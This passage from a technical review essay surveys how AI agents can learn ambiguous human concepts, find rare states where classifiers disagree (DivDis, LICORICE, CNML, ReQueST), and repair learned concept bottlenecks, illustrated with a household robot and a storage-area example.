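The borderline search presents users with questions they might otherwise never consider. Human annotators often raise such questions themselves. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) gives the example of a political scientist who hires people to find news reports of protests. The annotators soon ask whether labour strikes count and how many people must be present, and the researcher has to decide. Halterman and Keith say that language models "fail silently", since a model given only the question "Is this a protest?" will label every report without flagging unclear cases.

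The answers to those questions differ between existing projects. The table shows part of the researchers' comparison of four widely used sets of instructions.

| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | "A large number" | Three people | None implied | None |
| Violence by protesters | Included | Excluded | Included as a subclass | Included |
| Labour strikes | Included | Excluded | Included as a subclass | Not recorded |

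Annotators could therefore correctly label a report that angry youths smashed shop windows "yes" under one set and "no" under another.

Halterman and Keith also simulated what happens when labeling instructions are incomplete. In the simulation, peaceful protests had a small positive effect on an outcome, and violent ones had a strong negative effect. The researcher wanted to measure the effect of peaceful protests, but one version of the instructions did not mention violence. A standard method used 1,000 expert labels to correct 10,000 labels from a model. This removed the bias only when the instructions were complete. Otherwise the bias remained however accurate the model was, because the experts' labels did not separate violent protests from peaceful ones either.

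So checking a concept classifier against more of the user's labels will not expose a question that the user has never considered. Halterman and Keith point to published studies that skipped the definitions, but they did not measure how often models would ask questions if given the chance. They suggest that prompts demanding a label may discourage questions. Disagreement between people can expose some of the questions that a single user has not considered. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) used conflicting labels from crowd workers to find the ambiguous parts of a concept, and warned that treating such conflicts as poor work can penalise honest workers.

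### When a person acts on different concepts

An agent can also learn what a person wants by watching them, without labels. It usually assumes that the person understands the situation as the agent does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when that assumption is false.

In one example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. On some routes, she can reach the bakery only through a building that she does not know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows the building is unlocked and assumes that Alice knows too will conclude that she prefers fast food.

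The remedy is to infer her preferences and her understanding together. Let ζ be the path she took, R the value she puts on each outcome, and T̃ her own picture of where she can go. Then

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

Suppose Alice goes to the fast-food restaurant on two days when the bakery is behind the unlocked building, and to the bakery on a day when the way is open. Suppose also that people choose against their preference 10% of the time. If the observer assumes that she knows about the door, she made one such choice if she prefers fast food and two if she prefers the bakery, so fast food is nine times as likely. If the observer starts with even odds on whether she knows, the probability that she prefers the bakery rises to about 83%, because she could prefer the bakery and make all three trips simply by not knowing about the door.

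Rane and colleagues simulated this case on grids with solid blocks, some of which had passable squares called notches. When the simulated walker did not understand notches and preferred the enclosed goal, a program that inferred only preferences picked the wrong goal with high confidence. A program that also inferred whether the walker understood notches picked the right one. The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In this hard case, 70% of them identified the preferred goal, significantly better than chance, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases.

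The instructions told participants that some walkers might overlook the notches, so the experiment shows that people can take this possibility into account once they know of it, but not how often they would think of it unprompted. The program was also given in advance the feature that a walker might overlook. Outside a laboratory, an observer would have to consider many possible gaps in a person's understanding, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model could not do this.

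### When the user has no verdict

Alice had a definite preference that her actions concealed, but in other cases there may be no definite answer to uncover. In *Verifiability* (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. English has no rule that determines whether it is still a cat. Waismann called this feature of words *open texture*. A more exact rule can reduce ordinary vagueness, but open texture remains because an unforeseen case may still arise that the rule does not cover.

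A household robot can run into this problem in an ordinary situation, such as moving day, when every room is full of boxes. Its user has called rooms full of boxes "storage areas" and the bedroom a "bedroom", but may never have considered what to call a bedroom full of boxes.

If the user has no verdict on a state s, c(s) is undefined, so neither a yes nor a no from the classifier is wrong about what the user means. The classifier can still mislead the robot by being confident where the user would hesitate. An accuracy test with only yes-or-no labels will not detect this, because those labels do not record hesitation.

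Many people would still think one answer about the bedroom is better than the other, and they could defend this view in several ways.

On one view, the classifier is wrong if it departs from the user's considered verdict, which is what the user would say after learning the relevant facts and thinking the case over. The classifier can therefore be wrong about a state that nobody has judged. Agile Deliberation comes close to this standard, since participants label the test images after working on their definitions. But reflection may not lead to a single verdict. A user who sees creamy salads before sugary juices might draw the line differently from one who sees them in the opposite order. Saul Kripke raised a deeper problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which is that people are disposed to make mistakes when they apply a word. To exclude those mistakes, we have to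 specify the conditions under which a person judges correctly, and it is hard to do that without already assuming what the word means.

Perhaps the user creates the answer by giving it. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park and asks whether it covers roller skates. The word does not settle the matter, so a judge has to choose, with the aims of the rule in mind. On this view, a classifier can be wrong only after the user has ruled, and only if it departs from the ruling. This fits concept evolution well, but it makes the user's rulings too hard to criticise. A user who spends 1.7 seconds on a picture of the bedroom, answers no, and later finds the robot among the crockery would say that the label was a mistake. Rulings may also fail to last. *Conceptual Revision in Action* discusses Edouard Machery's argument that people will not easily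 revise some concepts, such as "innate", because they are drawn to features of the existing concepts. Similarly, a user who rules that the garage is no longer a storage area may go on treating it as one.

A word's meaning might instead be set by everyone who uses it. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Tyler Burge describes a patient who believes that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. People can therefore be wrong about their own words, and a classifier trained on a crowd's labels might be right where its user is wrong. But the volunteer who excluded posters of stop signs understood the phrase and was using it more narrowly for a particular purpose, so a correction like the doctor's would not apply. The four definitions of "protest" also show that experts can disagree about what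 a word covers. In a case that is new to everyone, the community may have no answer either.

For an agent that serves one person, common usage is a sensible first guess about what a word means, but the user's considered judgment should override it. If common usage doesn't settle whether the bedroom full of boxes is a "storage area" and the user is away, the robot has to compare what would be lost by staying out with the damage it might do by going in.

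## Methods for finding disagreements before the agent acts on them

A robot that stops outside a bedroom full of boxes while its user is away has found the doubtful state too late. The user could have answered a question about that room in a second or two, but random sampling seldom picks such a room out of thousands of ordinary ones. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose better questions, which differ mainly in what a designer must already have: a store of unlabelled images, a classifier that estimates its own uncertainty, or a simulator of the agent's surroundings.

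### Classifiers that fit the labels but differ elsewhere

A robot can record images all day without anyone labelling them. A set of 30,000 unlabelled images may well include some from a rare region that 300 labelled images would almost certainly miss.

Lee and colleagues introduced DivDis in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. The method uses unlabelled images to search for different concepts that fit the same labels. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, to fit the labels but give different answers on the unlabelled images. The user then labels a few of the images on which the heads differ most, and the system keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

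Suppose every labelled image shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A classifier could learn the animal or the background, and both would fit. The unlabelled store has 100 images, 25 of each combination of animal and background. Training minimises

Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ B(fᵢ).

Here L is a head's error on the labelled images, and I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled ones. B measures how far a head's proportion of "cow" answers on the unlabelled images is from an expected proportion, such as the one in the labelled data. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties.

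| First head | Second head | Images on which they agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Animal | 100 | 1 bit |
| Animal | Always the opposite of the first | 0 | 1 bit |
| Animal | Always "cow" | 50 | 0 bits |
| Animal | Background | 50 | 0 bits |

Penalising agreement alone would favour the second row, where one head reverses the other's answers, even though both rely on the same feature. Penalising mutual information rules out that pair, and B rules out the head that always answers "cow". The remaining pair is useful because the user's label for a single picture of a cow on sand shows which head they want. Another picture of a camel on sand would not distinguish the two heads.

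Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. In the labelled images, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, but the unlabelled images also included the other combinations. They used 16 labels to choose between two heads and measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it was lowest. DivDis reached 82.4%. Two networks trained independently reached 34.8%, and using labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%. Both networks had apparently learned to rely on the background, so asking the user to choose between them helped little.

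DivDis does less well when there are many possible cues or some are hard to learn. In another test, each image combined four small pictures, any one of which could determine the label. With four heads, the best head for each cue scored 99% on handwritten digits, 75% on house numbers and 66% on clothing, but only 53% on photographs of vehicles, where chance is 50%. On celebrity photographs with a partly reliable misleading cue, DivDis scored 55% on the worst group. A rival method scored 81% when tuned with labels for the misleading cue and 41% when tuned without them.

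The method also depends on how often the cues conflict in the unlabelled images. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines the *spurious ratio* of an unintended classifier as the proportion of images it classifies correctly. In the cow and camel example, this ratio is 1 for the background classifier on the labelled images and 0.5 on the unlabelled ones. If both answers are equally common and errors are equally likely in each direction, a classifier with spurious ratio r has 1 − H(r) bits of mutual information with the correct one, where H is the entropy in bits. The penalty for the right pair of heads is therefore zero at r = 0.5 but 0.92 bits at r = 0.99, almost as much as for two identical heads.

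When a state is rare, the spurious ratio is usually close to 1. Suppose the household robot's unlabelled store has the same make-up as the 1,000 labelled photographs in the earlier example, where only one emptied storeroom and one bedroom full of boxes separate "storage area" from "boxes in view". Two heads that both detect storage share 0.469 bits of mutual information. If one detects storage and the other detects boxes, they share 0.450 bits, which lowers the penalty by only 4%. Training could lower it much further by making one head wrong about ordinary rooms. The loss therefore does little to make the heads differ on the two photographs that matter, even though the store contains both.

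### HappyFaces and concept extrapolation

The researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term *concept extrapolation* for extending a concept to situations where the features that once defined it no longer occur together. Some cases are easy, such as recognising a car in a new colour. In others, the concept can reasonably be extended in more than one way. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he gives the example of temperature, whose everyday meaning was extended both to a quantity in physics and to the sensation of feeling hot or cold.

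Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built a benchmark called HappyFaces to test the idea. Each image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" and the others "SAD", so the labels could refer to the expression or to the text. A second, unlabelled set includes some images in which the two conflict. The task is to produce one classifier for each interpretation. A person can then choose between them by labelling a single conflicting image. If all four combinations of expression and word were equally common, a system that learned only the text would still average 75% across the two interpretations, because it would get every word right and half of the expressions.

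The benchmark varies the proportion of conflicting images, called the mix rate. Aligned AI found that DivDis worked best at a mix rate of around 50%, as expected from its mutual information penalty, and developed its own method for lower rates. Low rates are a more realistic test for an agent that rarely encounters an emptied storeroom.

Armstrong also gave an example in which the features worth separating depend on the unlabelled images. Each image shows one digit above another, labelled "zero" when both are zeros and "one" when both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also be enough to fit the labels. The two digits are the features worth separating if the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, but other features become relevant if they include digits with mismatched left and right halves. Features that always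 occur together in the unlabelled images will stay merged, however many classifiers the designer trains.

The theory behind concept extrapolation has been harder to develop. Armstrong told AXRP that his first mathematical version was so general that he could easily construct examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. He had come to see the question as more experimental than theoretical, and planned to extend the work from image classifiers to agents that learn from reward. He also believed, but had not proved, that extrapolation could help with grounding. For an AI system trained on videos of happy people, "videos of happy people" fits the data best, but "happy people in the world" should be among the next simplest explanations. If so, a method that generates several candidates has a good chance of including the intended one.

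### Disagreement within an ensemble

A designer can also train several copies of a classifier from different random starting points and ask the user about the states where they disagree. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, applied this to agents whose policies contain a concept bottleneck. Their method divides the user's labels over several rounds, each with four steps:

1. The agent follows its current policy and keeps a random selection of the states it visits, so that the candidates are not mostly near-copies of each other.
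2. The system trains an ensemble of concept classifiers on all the labels so far.
3. It asks for labels on the states where the ensemble disagrees most, retraining the ensemble after each batch.
4. It trains the policy's concept predictor on the labels, holds that part fixed, and trains the rest of the policy to earn more reward.

For a yes-or-no concept, the disagreement score is the proportion of classifiers whose output is in the minority. If three of five output yes and two output no, the score is 0.4. The score is zero when all five agree.

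Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE on five simple games. It earned nearly the maximum reward in each, using 300 to 500 labels in three games and 3,000 to 5,000 in the other two. An earlier method needed at least a million labels. Spreading the requests for labels over several rounds mattered most in a pole-balancing game, where reward fell from 100% of the maximum to 53% when the system used a single round. Later rounds let the user label states that the agent reaches only as its policy improves.

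In a game of dodging moving obstacles, removing the disagreement score lowered reward from 99% to 58%, although the average concept error rounded to zero both with and without the score. The remaining errors may have been in a few important states, but the results are averages over only five runs.

The labels came from the games' own records, so they didn't include the hesitation a person would show. When the researchers instead used the language model GPT-4o to label a game with a key and a locked door, it got 30% of the concepts wrong, and the policy trained on its labels got 31% wrong. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but an ensemble cannot expose a mistake that the labeller makes consistently, because every member learns it.

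The members can also share a mistake when the labels are correct. If each of five classifiers independently had a 20% chance of calling an emptied storeroom "not storage", all five would make that mistake about once in 3,000 times. If they have all learned to detect boxes, they will all misclassify the storeroom, and the disagreement score will be zero. The bird experiment suggests that the second case is more realistic, since independently trained networks ended up relying on the same background.

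### Choosing which concept to ask about

When a system uses several concepts, it has to choose which case to ask about and which concept to ask about for that case. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice for a model that predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. The model scores each answer on ten concepts, including helpfulness, honesty and readability, and combines the scores using weights that depend on the question. Each query asks which answer is better on one concept.

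The paper's best rule selects the label with the highest expected information gain, which is the entropy of the model's average prediction minus the average entropy of its individual predictions. (The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, which would make the score negative.) If two versions of a model both give a 50% chance that the first answer is more honest, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If one version gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

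The rule therefore favours questions where plausible versions of the model make confident but conflicting predictions, and skips those where every version is uncertain. This saves labels when the doubt comes from noise. But if every version of a household robot's classifier has learned that parcels in a hall could get either label, the robot could end up never asking about the hall alcove.

In experiments by Laguna and colleagues, choosing concepts by information gain improved concept accuracy faster than random selection. Choosing the concept whose prediction varied most made little difference. A rule that also considered how much each concept affected the final score came second. None of the rules clearly changed how well the model predicted preferences, so a test of its final decisions would not have shown the improvement. The concept labels came from GPT-4o, so the results do not show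 how well information gain would work with a person who changes their mind.

### Concept models that abstain

*Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, 2022) describes a concept bottleneck model that withholds its concepts when its confidence in them is low. The concept predictor also learns to give the final answer directly. If no concept has a predicted probability above 0.75, the model discards the concepts and uses the direct answer.

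In one test, models had to tell whether a photograph showed something alive, using ten concepts such as "frog" and "truck". The researchers removed some of the concept labels from the training data.

| Concept labels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs for which the model gave concepts | 65% | 42% | 11% | 0.5% |
| F1 score of the concepts it gave | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
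| Accuracy of its final answers | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Accuracy of an ordinary bottleneck | 95% | 88% | 84% | 50% |

The final answers stayed accurate because the model almost stopped using its concepts. That may suit a classifier that has to answer every question, but an agent with this design would act in the doubtful states without using the concept its user taught it. Using the same signal to request a label would be safer.

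The threshold would also have to change. Lockhart and colleagues designed their tests so that exactly one concept applied to each image, which makes the highest probability a reasonable measure of confidence. A household robot may be 99% sure that boxes are in view but only 50% sure that the room is a storage area. Under their rule, it would not abstain, because the highest probability is 99%. In an empty corridor, it would abstain even if it was sure that neither concept applied, because both probabilities would be low.

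### Fitting the same state with each label

A classifier's confidence in an unfamiliar state may have no basis in the data. *Conditional normalised maximum likelihood* (CNML) tests this by training the classifier twice, once with the new state added to the data as a yes and once with it added as a no. If the classifier can fit both labels easily, the existing data say little about the state. Let p₁ be the probability of yes after the first fit and p₀ the probability of no after the second. The method then estimates the probability of yes as

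p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, prove a simple formula for a classifier that learns about each state separately. Suppose the data contain G yes examples and N no examples of a state. Adding a yes gives p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1), and adding a no gives p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1), so the estimate is

(G + 1) / (N + G + 2).

The estimate is 1/2 with no examples, 1/3 after one example labeled "no", and 1/100 after 98 such examples. With an ordinary classifier of the same kind, the estimate would drop to zero after the first "no".

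Training a neural network twice for every state would take too long. MURAL first trains a network to be a good starting point, from which one small update for each label closely approximates the full training. In seven simulated tasks, including mazes, robot arms and a robot hand, agents using MURAL generally learned faster than those using an ordinary success classifier. These results don't show whether the doubt was greatest where the classifier was wrong.

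Li and colleagues used the estimate as a reward, which draws an agent towards unfamiliar states in search of success. For an agent that must avoid a concept, the designer could use it as a penalty instead. If the penalty were twice the estimate, the ladder agent would lose one point in each unfamiliar state. It would lose four points by crossing four such states, more than the two-point bonus, so it would stay out. But it would also avoid harmless places it had never seen.

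Like VICE, MURAL treats every state the agent visits as a negative example. An agent that avoids a concept would need negative examples from the user instead.

Even then, the method depends on which states the network represents similarly. If it represents a dark storeroom much like a corridor that the user has often labelled no, it cannot easily fit a yes for the storeroom without fitting the corridor labels worse, so it remains confident that the storeroom is not storage. A network flexible enough to memorise single images, by contrast, could fit either label to almost any state and would be uncertain about nearly all of them.

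### Showing the user behaviour that has not happened

The methods so far choose among states that someone has recorded or the agent has reached. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) generate new ones. Their method, ReQueST, trains a model of the environment that predicts what the agent would see after each action. ReQueST uses this model to generate sequences of behaviour, and the user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral. An ensemble of classifiers trained on these labels sets the agent's reward.

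To choose a sequence τ, ReQueST maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful the sequence should be as a question, p(τ) is its probability under the model of the environment, and λ sets how realistic the sequence has to be. There are four versions of J.

| Behaviour the user sees | What J measures | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed | Disagreement within the ensemble | Steps on which the labels so far leave the reward unclear |
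| High-scoring | Total predicted reward | Behaviour that the classifiers wrongly reward |
| Low-scoring | Total predicted reward, with the sign reversed | Harmless steps classed as unsafe, along with more examples of real danger |
| Novel | Distance from behaviour the user has labelled | Steps unlike anything in the labels |

ReQueST ranks whole sequences by reward, so its high-scoring sequences could reveal the mistakes that Singh and colleagues' query rule would miss in an agent avoiding a concept. In the ladder game, an undetected trip through the storage area would rank highest, and the user would see it before the agent made it.

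Reddy and colleagues tested safety in a simple navigation task. During training, the agent started in the corner of a square opposite a trap. In the test, it started beside the trap. ReQueST classified all the unsafe states correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods limited to feedback on behaviour in the training environment recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents fell into the trap 75% of the time.

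The researchers designed this test so that behaviour restricted to the training environment could not succeed. Each state was also a pair of coordinates, so ReQueST could depict every position perfectly. A program supplied the labels. In a test with handwritten digits, the labelled examples included only the digits 5 to 9 and the test used 0 to 4, but the generator had trained on images of all ten digits. Neither experiment tested whether ReQueST could find a rare state that its generator had never seen.

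The best value of λ differed between tasks. Navigation needed unrealistic sequences because realistic ones stayed away from the trap. In a car-racing game, sequences that followed the learned model exactly worked best. Reddy and colleagues point out that users may find unrealistic scenes hard to interpret, a difficulty their simulated users did not have.

### What people made of generated scenes

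Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the same idea with real people. An agent had to collect apples on a platform without falling off the edge, seeing only what was in front of it. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to provide data for the generator. Others spent ten hours watching generated clips and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment.

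Training the ReQueST agent caused between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than training a conventional one, depending on the size of the platform. The conventional agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. All the falls in ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. However, the ReQueST agent was less capable, collecting two of the three apples on average while the conventional agent collected all three.

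When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall, the results were about as safe. The generator did not have to depict the fall, because people could recognise danger as the agent approached the edge. The researchers note that some dangers give no such warning, as when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor. A storeroom behind an ordinary-looking door gives no warning either, because the approach to it looks like the approach to any other room.

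The generated clips were often poor. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips could degrade into a jumble of colours. In a second task, the agent had to avoid touching certain red blocks. If the blocks were not visible in the first frame, the generator put them in arbitrary places, so the researchers restricted where the agent could start. Generators have improved since 2022, but any model that must predict what is out of view, such as behind a closed door, still has this problem.

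The researchers told contractors to draw a score of zero if a clip was too blurry to follow, the same score as for looking at a blank wall, and to treat an apple as absent if they were unsure about it. Both rules are sensible for an agent looking for apples, because they keep it from pursuing apples that aren't there. If the agent had to avoid storage areas, the same rules would lead contractors to mark an unrecognisable storeroom as harmless, so users would need a separate answer for "I can't tell".

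Random clips seldom showed the important events. Only about 10 of the first 500 contained an apple being eaten. The researchers also found that a reward model's error on held-out clips predicted the agent's performance fairly poorly, partly because the clips did not represent the states the agent would later visit. They ended up comparing reward models by running the agent in the actual environment, which a designer cannot safely do with a real cliff.

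### Mistakes that survive several methods

Using more than one method seems a sensible precaution. If three methods each independently missed 20% of the rare regions, together they would miss only 0.8%. Whether their misses are independent depends on where the methods get their data. The table gives the likely result for three states that a household robot might misjudge, assuming it learned "storage area" mostly from boxes in daylight.

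| Method | Emptied storeroom, in one recording out of 1,000 | Dark storeroom, in no recording | Alcove where parcels pile up, common in the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Probably missed, because boxes and storage almost always coincide | Missed | Found if the heads draw the boundary in different places |
| Ensemble disagreement | Missed if every member detects boxes | Missed until the robot gets there | Probably found |
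| CNML | Found if the room looks unlike those labelled no | Doubted on arrival, unless it looks like a corridor | Doubted if similar places have mixed labels |
| ReQueST | Found if a route through it pays and the generator can depict it without boxes | Missed unless the generator can darken a room realistically | Shown if the classifiers disagree about it or a route through it pays |

The dark storeroom is the hardest case because no recording shows it. DivDis has nothing to compare, and a generator trained on the same recordings has had no examples of dark rooms to learn from, so combining the two methods gives little protection. CNML could still help at the last moment if the robot can see into the room from the doorway and stops to ask. An ensemble could also help then, if its members make different predictions about the room.

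The disagreement about the alcove is easier to find but harder to settle. Most of these methods assume that the user's answer is correct and that one answer is enough. But an uncertain user who must choose yes or no may answer arbitrarily, and the system will treat that answer like any other. The experiments mostly used a program or another model in place of a person.

A wrong answer can also make the mistake harder to find again. Suppose ReQueST shows a blurred picture of the dark storeroom, and the user takes it for a corridor and answers no. That answer reduces disagreement among the classifiers in the ensemble. CNML's estimate for that state drops from 1/2 to 1/3 in the simplest case, and a network may apply the answer to similar dark rooms. The storeroom also no longer counts as novel, so the system is less likely to show it to the user again.

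## Methods for repairing a learned concept

Suppose the user of a household robot finds it in the emptied storeroom and labels a photograph of the room as a storage area. The simplest repair is to retrain the classifier with this label added, but that may correct its output for that photograph and few others.

A good repair has to correct the case the user found, extend to similar cases that nobody has labelled, and leave earlier correct classifications unchanged. These aims can conflict. For example, a classifier that labelled every empty room a storage area would classify the storeroom correctly at any time of day, but it would also keep the robot out of an unfurnished hall.

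Correcting a learned concept on known cases does not guarantee that it will be right on others. Kutasov and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a similar gap in language models (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits.

The table shows what researchers measured for six kinds of repair. "Partly" in the last column means that they reported scores in which gains could hide losses.

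| Repair | Cases already found | Similar new cases | Earlier correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidding a misleading feature | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Storing and reusing a correction | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Learning first from a simple description | No | Yes | No |
| Adapting a bottleneck without labels | Yes | Partly | No |
| Changing how a robot reads instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relabelling after a definition changes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

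### Telling the model which features to ignore

A label can show that a classifier's answer was wrong, but not why. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) let the user also correct the classifier's reason for its answer. Their models sorted computer-drawn scenes into three classes. Scenes in the first class contained a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube was always grey in the training images but could be any colour in the test images.

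The researchers' model first lists each object's shape, size, colour and material, and a second network then chooses the class from that list. A standard method estimates the importance eⱼ of each entry j to the choice. If aⱼ is 1 for entries that should not matter and 0 for the rest, training minimises, in simplified form,

L + λ Σ (aⱼ eⱼ)²,

where L is the ordinary error and λ sets the strength of the correction.

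Highlighting the relevant objects in the picture raised an ordinary image network's accuracy only from 70.3% to 70.8%. The cube was the right object to look at, but a highlight cannot show that its colour is irrelevant. Feedback on the list of properties worked better. When Stammer and colleagues supplied the correct rule for each class, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 91.3%. A program gave this feedback, and the network that listed the properties had already learned them from labelled scenes.

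They also tried a single rule for all classes, "never use grey". Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes were equally large, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Perhaps the repaired model assigned more scenes of every kind to the first class. The results varied a good deal between runs, but they show how overall accuracy can rise even when the model misclassifies scenes it used to get right. A robot told to ignore boxes could lose accuracy in the same way, because boxes are often good evidence of a storage area.

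Removing one misleading cue can also expose another. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues studied networks that classify an image by comparing its patches with patches stored from training. The user looks at each stored patch and the training images that match it best, then marks the patch "forget" or "keep". Further training penalises the network for responding to anything similar to a patch marked "forget".

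In one test, the researchers added coloured squares to the training images of three bird species. After the user marked one example of each square, the network did as well as one trained without any squares. A rival method, which asks users to mark the relevant pixels, did worse even with every training image marked.

The network took longer to repair on natural photographs. At first it relied on branches and sky. After the user forbade the branches behind one species, the network began to rely on a chain in the background. Two rounds of corrections removed all the cues the user objected to. The average F1 score over five species rose from 0.56 to 0.62, although the score for one species fell from 0.77 to 0.75. On chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients and healthy people, the same method raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54.

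*Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (2021) penalises any learned concept that resembles a forbidden one, so that the model cannot relearn a near-copy of it. Deleting a concept outright is less reliable. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) points out that the remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, and that a model which relied heavily on the deleted concept may do badly without it. Its method therefore retrains the model after the deletion. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead estimates what the retrained model would have been, without training it.

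### Storing a correction and using it again

An intervention on a concept bottleneck normally corrects the model's prediction for one input, and the model repeats the mistake on the next. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory that stores each correction with the model's internal representation of the input. When a new input is close enough to a stored mistake, the model applies the same correction.

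If the distance that counts as close is too small, the correction seldom carries over, but if it is too large, the correction makes correct answers wrong. The researchers aimed for the largest distance at which reused corrections did no such harm, and checked this on the training data.

They tested the memory on bird photographs altered by noise, blur and similar changes, and on two sets of handwritten digits that the model had to classify as odd or even. In one set, they had removed 95% of the nines from the training data. In the other, each digit had a misleading colour during training. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct.

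| Test | Inputs near a stored mistake, before → after | All inputs, before → after | All inputs, after further training instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered birds | 5.0 → 88.7 | 64.8 → 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Few nines in training | 22.5 → 93.7 | 91.2 → 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Misleading colours | 20.1 → 85.9 | 68.6 → 74.9 | 88.1 |

The corrections worked very well where the model reused them, but it reused them on few inputs. Judging by the figures, the memory was applied to about a seventh of the original errors on the birds, a third on the digits with few nines, and a quarter on the digits with misleading colours. Further training on the same corrected examples did better on the birds and the misleadingly coloured digits. The memory did better on the digits with few nines, which is the case most like a rare state, but this is a single experiment.

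A user can also inspect the memory and delete a mistaken correction, which is hard to do after retraining. Steinmann and colleagues simulated the user and assumed every correction was right. Their method also applies a correction to states that the model represents similarly, so if the robot represents an emptied storeroom much like an empty bedroom, a correction about the storeroom will spread to bedrooms.

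### Starting from a simpler description

A classifier that works from camera images has to learn that the same room can look different in different light. A list of the room's contents does not change when the lights go off, so if the user teaches the concept from such a list, one label can cover the room in every kind of light.

Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, used this idea to teach a robot arm nine spatial concepts, including "near", "above" and "upright". Their method has three steps:

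1. In a simulator, the user labels arrangements of two objects. A small network learns the concept from the objects' positions, orientations and sizes, which the simulator knows exactly.
2. This network labels 80,000 random simulated arrangements.
3. A larger network learns the concept from those labels, using only what the robot's depth camera would detect.

PRESCA also used automatic labels, from image patches its user had marked, but these depended on how similar the images looked.

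The final network classified at least 80% of new arrangements correctly for most of the nine concepts after training with 500 answers from the user, which an expert can give in about ten minutes. A network trained directly on the camera data with the same number of answers did no better than chance on the six concepts that depend on an object's shape and orientation, such as which way up a mug is.

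Many of the concepts rarely apply in random arrangements, so the method has to search for positive examples. It creates variations of arrangements that the user has already labelled with the rarer answer, and mixes them with random arrangements and ones near the current boundary. The user can also answer general questions, such as whether object size matters, and the method then drops irrelevant measurements. This sped up learning for all nine concepts.

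A program supplied the answers in these experiments. Learning held up when the researchers reversed between 1% and 10% of the labels at random, but a person's mistakes are more likely to cluster in the difficult cases. If the small network is wrong about 5% of the random arrangements, it also gives the larger network 4,000 wrong labels, and the larger network will learn any pattern in them. Bobu and colleagues taught new concepts, so they did not test whether the method preserves verdicts from an earlier classifier.

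The method could help the household robot with the dark storeroom if a simulator can render the room convincingly in the dark. It would not help with the alcove where parcels pile up, because the user is unsure about the alcove even with a complete list of its contents.

### Adapting to new conditions without labels

In *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) adapt a concept bottleneck to changed conditions when nobody is available to label new data. They use only unlabelled images from the new setting, and the large pretrained model that supplies the bottleneck's input stays fixed. They identify three parts that can fail and adapt each one differently.

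| What goes wrong | Example | What the method adapts |
|---|---|---|
| The concept scores change although the meaning has not | Noise or blur | The concept detectors |
| The final decision relies on concepts that no longer fit | Water birds on a land background | The weight of each concept |
| No concept covers what the decision needs | A new setting with new features | The list, by adding concepts |

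The best part to adapt depends on what changed. When noise was the problem, adapting the detectors alone did better than adapting all three parts. When backgrounds changed, adapting the weights alone did about as well as adapting all three, or better. On birds with swapped backgrounds, adapting all three raised one bottleneck's accuracy from 32.0% to 60.7%.

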